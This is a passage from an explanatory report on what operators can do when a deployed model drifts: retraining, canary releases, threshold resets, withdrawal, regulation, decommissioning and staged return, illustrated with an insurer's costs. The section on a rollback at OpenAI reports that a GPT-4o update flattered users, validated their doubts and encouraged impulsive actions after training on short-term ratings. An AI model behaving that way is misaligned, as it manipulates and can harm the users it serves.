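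Suppose that 5% of all the insurer's claims are fraudulent, but 30% of those in band C are. A model retrained only on band C would learn a fraud rate six times too high. Under hidden drift, it would also miss most of the new errors, which are in band A.

Retraining on a selected group can go wrong even if nothing has drifted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. The example can be described as a lender whose applicants are 90% type A and 10% type B, all of whom would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative. It gives type B a repayment probability of σ(θ) and type A one of σ(−θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Raising θ therefore raises the predicted probability for type B and lowers it for type A.

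With labels for everyone, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives both types a probability of 50%. But if θ starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only type B. It sees all of them repay, and retraining raises θ as far as it can go. At θ = 5, the model gives type A a 0.7% chance of repaying. All of them would repay, but the lender never finds out because it never lends to them.

The insurer can avoid this trap by reviewing a random sample of the claims it would otherwise automate, and weighting each label by

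1 / (probability that a person reviewed the claim)

If people review all 1,000 claims in band C and a random 5% of the other 9,000, the insurer gets 1,450 labels a day. Each label from band C counts once and each of the 450 others counts 20 times, so together they represent all 10,000 claims. The 450 random reviews cost an extra $4,500 a day. A reviewer's mistake in the random sample also counts 20 times, so those labels deserve a second check.

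Weighting can't help with cases that had no chance of review, such as the lender's type A applicants. For these cases, Valdrighi and colleagues train the model against the worst outcome within a plausible range for the missing labels. In a simulated lending market, this worked nearly as well as training with every label.

### A test of retraining, alerting and rolling back

Sadeghian and colleagues compared their policy with six others on 13 data streams. Eight were unaltered real streams, and five were real streams to which they had added drift or corruption. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks, measured in units of one prediction error.

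Their policy was not always the best. When a retraining cost the same as one error, retraining either on a fixed schedule or whenever a detector fired was best or joint best on every stream. This is unsurprising, since retraining at that price is almost free. If retraining costs the insurer $300,000 and an error costs $200, the ratio of retraining cost to error cost is 1,500.

At higher prices, their policy did better on four streams than scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining or doing nothing, but on each stream it beat all three only within a range of prices.

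| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, corruption then abrupt drift | 41–1,013 |
| Forest cover, unmodified | 146–1,706 |
| Forest cover, gradual drift | 162–1,984 |
| Electricity prices, abrupt drift | 237–961 |

Below these ranges it was better to retrain more often, and above them it was better to do nothing. The insurer's ratio of 1,500 is within the range for both forest-cover streams and above it for both electricity streams. But the ranges also depend on how many cases a new model handles, so the electricity results don't mean that the insurer should do nothing. The electricity data contain about 45,000 cases, which the insurer handles in four and a half days. The evidence is also limited because the four streams come from only two datasets.

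A stronger competing policy compared the expected benefit of retraining with the penalty assigned to it. It outperformed the paper's policy on 10 of the 13 streams when each retraining counted as up to ten errors, and on seven when it counted as 1,000.

Retraining less often can work better, even if each update requires few resources. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, V and Ji (2026) tested update schedules on flight delay predictions. A learned policy that updated the model in 1.6% of periods had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a fixed schedule that updated it in 10% of periods. But all the models were close to chance when both classes counted equally, so this is weak evidence about models that work.

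None of these experiments tests human review. Under Sadeghian and colleagues' policy, the old model keeps making the decisions after an alert, so a policy that could only raise alerts produced exactly the same predictions as doing nothing. Sending doubtful cases to people would have changed the decisions and might have strengthened the case for waiting before retraining.

### What a canary release is worth

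When one retraining was weighted the same as one error, removing the canary release from Sadeghian and colleagues' policy surprisingly raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams and lowered it on only one. The removal also eliminated rollbacks, which could only happen during a canary release. Adding a canary release to detector-triggered retraining lowered the score on 11 streams because it discarded too many models that would have been improvements.

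The insurer's figures help explain why. After visible drift, a good new model saves $34,000 a day compared with reviewing bands B and C. Suppose a bad one would cost an extra $100,000 a day. A canary release at 20% keeps the new model away from 80% of the claims, so the insurer gives up $27,200 a day if the model is good and avoids losing $80,000 a day if the model is bad. If the insurer could spot a bad model just as quickly without the canary release, the release would be worthwhile only if the chance of a bad model were above 25%. After hidden drift, a good model saves $118,000 a day, which raises the break-even chance to 54%.

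A canary release is most useful when the old model still works reasonably well, as with a routine update. When the old model is failing badly, continuing to use it for most cases is expensive, so the insurer might prefer a short canary release that would catch only a disastrous fault in the new model, followed by heavy auditing.

The calculation assumes that the insurer can undo the harm from a bad model at a known price. This isn't true of models that screen patients or control machinery, so the result is a poor reason to skip the canary release for them. It would also be unwise to skip it without another way to notice a bad model.

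### Moving only the threshold

Brom and Weigang's system is closer to human review because it sends low-confidence requests to a person. It comes with what they call a promise that at least 95% of the decisions it makes alone will be correct. The promise applies to those decisions as a group and doesn't cover how many requests go to people.

Each simulated stream had 9,000 requests, with a change between the 3,000th and the 5,000th. The change was one of three types of drift: requests on new topics appeared, two pairs of request types swapped labels (concept drift), or the language changed from Portuguese to English, which turned out to be harmless. The system got labels for every request it sent to a person and for a random 5% of the rest. Each wrong automatic decision carried a penalty of 10 and each review a penalty of 1, while retraining carried none.

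The table shows five of the nine methods under the two harmful drifts. "Broken" is the share of post-change 500-request periods in which automatic decisions were less than 95% accurate.

| Method | Cost per request, new topics | Broken, new topics | Cost per request, swapped labels | Broken, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold every 500 requests | 0.67 | 37% | 0.77 | 21% |
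| Re-estimate accuracy at each confidence level | 0.74 | 57% | 0.78 | 38% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 0.72 | 83% | 0.81 | 62% |
| Retrain when audits show a broken promise | 0.76 | 86% | 0.83 | 93% |
| Do nothing | 0.92 | 94% | 0.88 | 96% |

Resetting the threshold with the Learn then Test method cost least and met the guarantee most often, even though it left the model unchanged. Re-estimating accuracy at each confidence level also left the model unchanged, and became much more reliable when it discounted old labels faster. The share of periods that missed the guarantee then fell to 26% with new topics and 22% with swapped labels.

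Resetting the threshold required many more reviews than retraining after audits. It used 302 labels per 1,000 requests with new topics and 572 with swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for retraining. At the insurer's volume, resetting the threshold would require 3,020 or 5,720 reviews a day, or 76 or 143 reviewers. The simulation assumed that reviewers were always available and always correct.

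The result may also depend on the type of drift. A stricter threshold protects the promise only if scores above it still indicate correct answers. This is roughly true for the insurer under visible drift but not under hidden drift, where the new errors receive some of the highest scores.

Retraining also had little time to improve results, since each stream ended 4,000 to 6,000 requests after the change, which is about half a day of claims for the insurer. The audit-triggered method typically took about 1,900 requests to start its first retraining with new topics and 2,800 with swapped labels. Resetting the threshold had ranked last in preliminary runs on shorter streams, which also suggests that the ranking depends on the set-up. The comparison that favours resetting the threshold was exploratory. The comparison planned in advance tested whether the audit-triggered method would beat retraining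 on a schedule, and it did not.

Some of the trouble arose because the audit-triggered method chose a new threshold using recent labels, too many of which came from difficult requests that had been routed. When Brom and Weigang gave the randomly audited requests more weight, the share of broken periods fell by 18 percentage points with swapped labels but did not change detectably with new topics.

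When the change is mild, intervening less is often better. On news headlines from ten pairs of consecutive years, the audit-triggered method had the lowest average cost for nine pairs. Resetting the threshold had the lowest average cost for the tenth, where accuracy dropped the most.

### When retraining pays for itself

Suppose retraining costs the insurer $300,000, including labels and testing, and brings the daily cost back to the normal $54,000. The number of days it takes to pay for itself is

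$300,000 / (daily cost before − $54,000)

| Drift | Claims that people review | Daily cost before | Saving a day | Days to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Bands B and C | $88,000 | $34,000 | 8.8 |
| Visible | Band C | $100,000 | $46,000 | 6.5 |
| Hidden | Band C | $172,000 | $118,000 | 2.5 |
| Hidden | Band C and water damage | $86,600 | $32,600 | 9.2 |

The less effective human review is, the sooner retraining pays for itself. If an audit has traced the hidden drift to water-damage claims and people review those claims, retraining takes almost four times as long to pay for itself as it does when they review only band C.

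Those days begin when the new model takes over. During a 20-day repair after hidden drift, the insurer pays $2.36 million more than normal if people review only band C, and $652,000 more if they also review water damage. The broader review therefore saves about $1.7 million, far more than the retraining costs. Finishing the repair a day early saves $118,000 if people review only band C and $32,600 if they also review water damage.

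The calculation also depends on the drift lasting. If a hailstorm causes visible drift and the unusual claims stop five days after the new model takes over, the insurer has spent $300,000 to save $170,000. If they stop during the repair, it saves nothing. Retraining can also fail. If one attempt in three produced an unusable model, the average cost of a success would be $450,000, and the insurer would need about 13 days to recover that cost after visible drift.

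### A rollback at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was clearly more sycophantic than the one it replaced. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, the company began restoring an earlier version, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

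People's needs had hardly changed in three days, so the earlier version of GPT‑4o suited them about as well as before. The rollback also gave OpenAI time to repair the model properly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it was testing new fixes while people used the earlier version.

9to5Mac quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. The update might well have passed a canary release assessed by the same ratings, since people can enjoy flattery that does them no good. Tests of a new version should therefore include a measure that the developer didn't train it to maximise. OpenAI planned to let more users test models and give direct feedback before deployment.

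### Repairing a rented model

Many organisations rent a language model from a supplier and usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, the model version, the supplier or their own routing threshold.

Changing the prompt can be much faster than retraining. After the court ruling, an insurer with a rented model could add a sentence to the prompt explaining that standard policies now cover this type of water damage. The insurer would need no labelled claims for training, but it would still need some to check that the model applies the rule correctly and doesn't start approving other claims by mistake. It should then check its threshold, as after any change to the prompt.

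Recalibration may be harder if the supplier rounds its scores. Brom and Weigang did not rescale Jev's scores, because temperature scaling can't change a probability already rounded to 1.00.

A customer can roll back only if it knows the model has changed and the supplier still offers the old version. The GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had five major updates after its launch, all under the same name (Willison, 2025). Customers should choose a fixed version where the supplier allows it, and test each new version before switching. Even a small update can matter. Versions 1.13 and 1.14 of Jev made the same decision on 98.6% of Portuguese requests and 99.1% of English ones. If the insurer's decisions changed at the same rate, 90 to 140 claims a day would have a different outcome, though not necessarily a wrong one.

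Changing supplier is more like installing a new model, and needs the same tests on labelled cases and a canary release. The insurer can prepare by keeping a second supplier's model ready, with its own prompt and threshold.

The insurer could also train its own small model. At $10 a label, 4,000 labels would cost $40,000 and 8,000 would cost $80,000. The main reason to do this is that the insurer could then retrain the model itself and keep old versions for as long as it liked. Saving on the supplier's fees would not justify the expense, since Jev charges about 1.6 cents for 1,000 short requests.

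## Withdrawing a model from some or all of its work

Repairs take time, and routing helps only if something marks the outputs that are likely to be wrong. When neither is enough, the operator can stop the model from deciding some or all of its cases. The withdrawal can be limited to one kind of case, as it already is when the insurer sends every water-damage claim to a reviewer.

### Forms of withdrawal

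An operator can block a model from handling a type of case, such as water damage, or from making a type of decision. After the court ruling, the model's new mistakes are all wrongful refusals, so the insurer could let it approve water-damage claims and have people review only the ones it would refuse. An operator can also block a model from handling cases from a particular user group. If the model made more mistakes on claims written in Spanish, the insurer could give those claims to Spanish-speaking reviewers.

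Withdrawing a model from particular places suits vehicles. California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials declare a zone that driverless cars may not enter for as long as an incident lasts, according to Sierra Daily News. Cars already inside have to leave.

In all these examples, the operator needs to know which side of the boundary a case is on without relying on the part that has failed. If the insurer's model also sorted claims by type and labelled some water damage as storm damage, those claims would get past the block. Sorting claims by a question on the claim form would be safer.

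In an advice-only arrangement, the model still suggests answers but a person makes every decision. This is poor protection against a model that is badly wrong. Under hidden drift, the model makes mistakes on 497 of the 700 daily water-damage claims, or 71%. If reviewers see its answers and accept 20% of the wrong ones, as in the earlier example, they will make about 100 errors a day. If they decided the claims without the model and were wrong 5% of the time, they would make 35. Showing them the advice would cost the insurer an extra $13,000 a day. An advice-only arrangement makes more sense for a model that is usually right but whose rare mistakes are too serious to let through unchecked.

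An operator that suspends a model stops all of its work temporarily and keeps its software and data connections ready for its return. If the operator removes the model permanently, it can save the expense of maintaining them but has to find a lasting substitute.

### When withdrawal is better than routing

The table compares four responses to hidden drift. The last column assumes that reviewers are wrong on 15%, instead of 5%, of the claims they decide.

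| Response to hidden drift | Reviewers needed | Errors a day | Daily cost | Daily cost, less accurate reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model unreviewed | 0 | 1,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Review band C | 25 | 810 | $172,000 | $192,000 |
| Review band C and all water damage | 43 | 348 | $86,600 | $120,600 |
| Withdraw the model fully | 250 | 500 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

Deciding every claim by hand costs as much as leaving the drifted model unreviewed, and it takes 250 reviewers instead of the insurer's usual 25. But if the reviewers are wrong on 15% of claims, full withdrawal costs $400,000 a day, twice as much as doing nothing. This higher error rate may be more realistic, because a team expanded that quickly would include many people who were new or out of practice.

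Withdrawing the model only from water damage claims is much better, but the insurer can do this only because it knows what the wrong decisions have in common. If it didn't, it would have to choose between routing claims by confidence and withdrawing the model completely. If each error costs $200, reviewing band A as well costs more than it saves. An error would have to cost more than about $333 for full withdrawal to be better than reviewing bands B and C, assuming the reviewers are wrong on 5% of claims.

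Under visible drift, full withdrawal would not be justified however serious an error is, because people would make more errors deciding every case than would remain if they reviewed only bands B and C.

The case for withdrawing a model is stronger when the harm is severe or irreversible. An insurer can later pay a claim it wrongly refused, so it has less reason to stop the model before investigating. But withdrawal is cautious only if the substitute is safe. A hospital that switched off its stroke-detection software might delay treatment for patients whose strokes it would have caught.

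Withdrawal can also help when reviewers can't keep up. Waymo, for example, suspended its taxi service during the San Francisco blackout. The insurer could do something less drastic and hold the affected claims until the model works again. Over a 20-day repair, a water-damage claim would wait ten days on average. If a day's delay costs $1 per claim, and the repaired model is wrong on 1% of these claims, holding each day's 700 claims costs $8,400. Reviewing them costs $14,000, and letting the drifted model decide them costs $99,400. Reviewing becomes cheaper than holding if a day's delay costs more than about $1.80 per claim. The insurer would still need people to decide some of the claims, because the repair depends on their labels.

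### Why expected cost is not the only standard

Suppose an audit finds that the model is wrong on 8% of claims from one region and 3% of claims elsewhere, mostly because it refuses valid claims. The region sends in 600 claims a day. Human review would reduce the daily errors from 48 to 30, saving $3,600, but would cost $6,000. By Chow's rule, the insurer should leave these claims to the model.

That conclusion depends on the price the insurer puts on an error. A family that can't repair its roof may lose far more than $200, and the same families face the higher risk every time they claim. Under a rule against unequal treatment, a company can't offset harm to one group with savings on another. If the insurer limits the difference in error rates between regions, it has to meet that limit even when this raises its total costs. It should also check that reviewers treat the region's claims fairly,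 since reviewers with the same bias as the model wouldn't fix the problem.

A system's average safety record can look acceptable while one group bears most of the risk and gets none of the benefit. Total harm still matters, because a regulator that ignored it could ban a machine that was safer than the people who would replace it.

### What the rules say

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), the US bank guidance mentioned earlier for recalibration, contains little about withdrawal. It lists overlays (adjustments to a model's output), adjustment of the model itself and redevelopment as possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected. It mentions limits on use mainly for models that a bank urgently needs before validation is finished.

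The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace a version from 2011. It is not enforceable, so a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but the agencies can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers a bank's fraud classifier, for example, but excludes generative and agentic AI, such as an agent that settles customers' disputes. The agencies leave the controls for such agents to the bank's own risk management.

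The EU AI Act is binding and mentions withdrawal. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A provider is, roughly, an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

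These duties have not started yet. Amendments now in force moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

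Article 20 does not specify whether adding human review could count as correction. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", so hiring people to check the same outputs arguably leaves the system unchanged. A provider would have a better argument that it had corrected the system if it altered the software to withhold doubtful outputs and pass them to a person. This argument would be more convincing under visible drift, where the withheld outputs contain most of the errors, than under hidden drift, where most of the wrong answers would still go out. It would also depend on which requirement the system had broken, because human review cannot replace missing technical documentation.

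US medical device rules are clearer on a similar question. The Food and Drug Administration's regulation on corrections and removals, 21 CFR Part 806, defines "correction" to include relabelling and inspection, including patient monitoring. If a manufacturer found a fault in its software and told hospitals to have a radiologist check every output until it had a repair, this could plausibly be a correction. The manufacturer would have to report it within ten working days if its purpose was to reduce a risk to health.

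### Waymo's suspension from freeways

In 2026, Waymo withdrew its driverless taxis from freeways, brought them back and then had to withdraw them again. On 18 May, its cars drove into active construction zones in California (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*), and the company paused freeway rides that month. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It updated its software and announced in late July that freeway rides would resume, starting in Phoenix (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

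On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued, and so did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

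The freeway ban covers far more than construction zones, where most of the incidents happened. A narrower ban would have relied on the cars to recognise those zones, which they had repeatedly failed to do, whereas any map shows which roads are freeways. The nationwide pause was also sensible, because the cars in Phoenix may well have the same fault if they run the same software.

Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about construction zones. If it did apply to freeways, the ban could put passengers who switched to ordinary cars at greater risk. In finding an "imminent hazard", the DMV emphasised the construction workers in those zones, who would bear much of the risk without benefiting from the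 ride. This makes the ban reasonable even if nobody was hurt.

### What remains after a model is gone

Permanently removing a model can cause problems, because other systems may still depend on it. The course chapter *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends listing everything that supplies data to the model or uses its output, and warning everyone affected before switching it off. In its example, a bank retires a fraud detector but leaves a connection running, and customers receive false alarms. For critical systems, the chapter suggests briefly running the old and new systems side by side. If people are to take over the work, the organisation should have the manual process ready first.

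In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for the effects that persist after an organisation stops using an AI system. They include work procedures that still assume the model's outputs exist, records that contain its classifications, and harm to people it treated wrongly. Staff may also have lost the ability to do the work, like the accountants whose company discontinued their software. Frimpong suggests asking whether staff could competently do the original task today. Organisations would do better to ask this before they withdraw the model.

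Harm from a model can continue long after its withdrawal, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag applications as possible fraud, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. According to Frimpong, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, from whom it often demanded tens of thousands of euros. In more than 1,600 cases, youth-protection services removed children from their homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, over a year after the authority stopped using the algorithm. Government reports from that year show that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

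The algorithm alone didn't cause all of this, since officials decided to demand the money. But the case shows that switching off a model does nothing for people it has already harmed. Frimpong's other example is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. This example is much less informative because, as Frimpong acknowledges, there is no public evidence of how the tool affected Amazon's hiring afterwards.

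The insurer would also have to correct past decisions. If drift went unnoticed for 30 days, the model would have decided 21,000 water-damage claims and got about 14,900 wrong. Rechecking all 21,000 would cost $210,000 and take 25 reviewers 21 working days. If reviewers erred on 5% of claims, rechecking would reduce the number of errors by about 13,900, at about $15 per error. The insurer should also keep the wrong refusals out of its training data.

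Frimpong proposes a decommissioning protocol in which an organisation first defines in writing what triggers a withdrawal. It then preserves the model's outputs and decision logs, reviews what went wrong, offers people a way to challenge past decisions and names someone responsible for the remaining problems. Few organisations are likely to do this voluntarily, because the records could be used against them. Frimpong therefore argues that regulators or large customers should require the protocol, with some legal protection for honest disclosure.

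Preserving records can also conflict with protecting privacy. The course chapter advises organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, including copies in backups, unless the law requires them to keep it. The insurer could keep the records it needs to recheck refused claims until customers can no longer dispute the refusals, and delete the rest sooner.

### Giving work back to the model

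An operator should decide in advance when to withdraw a model and what the model must achieve to return, because a long queue or lost income can make an early return tempting during a failure. The standard for return should be stricter than the one for removal. Otherwise, chance variation in the audits could cause a model with an error rate close to the limit to go in and out of use.

Suppose the insurer blocks a type of claim when audits put the model's error rate above 10%. It tests a repaired model by running it on 200 blocked claims without acting on the answers, and a second reviewer checks every disagreement. If the insurer allowed up to 20 errors, a model with a true error rate of 10% would pass more than half the time. If it allowed only 10, that model would pass about 1% of the time, while a model with a 3% error rate would still pass about 96% of the time. The stricter standard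 would occasionally delay a good model, but the insurer could test it again the next day.

Waymo's return in July shows why a software update shouldn't be relied on as proof of a repair. Potter reports that the DMV now wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has given no timeline. A numerical standard would make the decision easier to check, but proving reliability can take a lot of testing. To be 95% sure that a car would wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 representative test encounters without a mistake.

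Two pilots in Utah show how an operator can hand over work to AI in stages. Both give AI a task for the first time, but the same method would suit a model returning to work after a failure. In October 2026, the state approved one of them, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

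Each stage provides stronger evidence than the last. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, they could be 95% sure that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 without a mistake, the limit would be about 0.6%. These figures assume that physicians notice every mistake and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. Reviewing 500 prescriptions also can't rule out a serious error that affects one patient in several thousand. That risk is more acceptable here because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

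The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and makes the company's safety protocol part of the contract. Any change to the protocol needs written approval signed by all the parties, so the company can't reduce the reviews on its own to save money.

An earlier pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers later check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately makes sense because success with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system will do well with antidepressants. The insurer could likewise return one type of claim to the model at a time.

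The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* explains that after about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This shows little about how the AI would perform alone, because practitioners could stop its mistakes before they reached patients. The cases where the AI and clinicians disagreed are more informative, and Doctronic rated their risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most.

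In a letter of 20 April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The dispute illustrates why the parties should agree beforehand on who can stop a model and on what evidence.

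A staged return also needs a plan for withdrawing the model again. If the insurer's model passed its test, reviewers could approve its next 200 water-damage decisions before they took effect, check the following 800 within a day, and then audit a random 5% of later decisions. If the error rate rose above 10% again at any stage, the insurer would return all water-damage claims to reviewers and look for a different repair before running another test.
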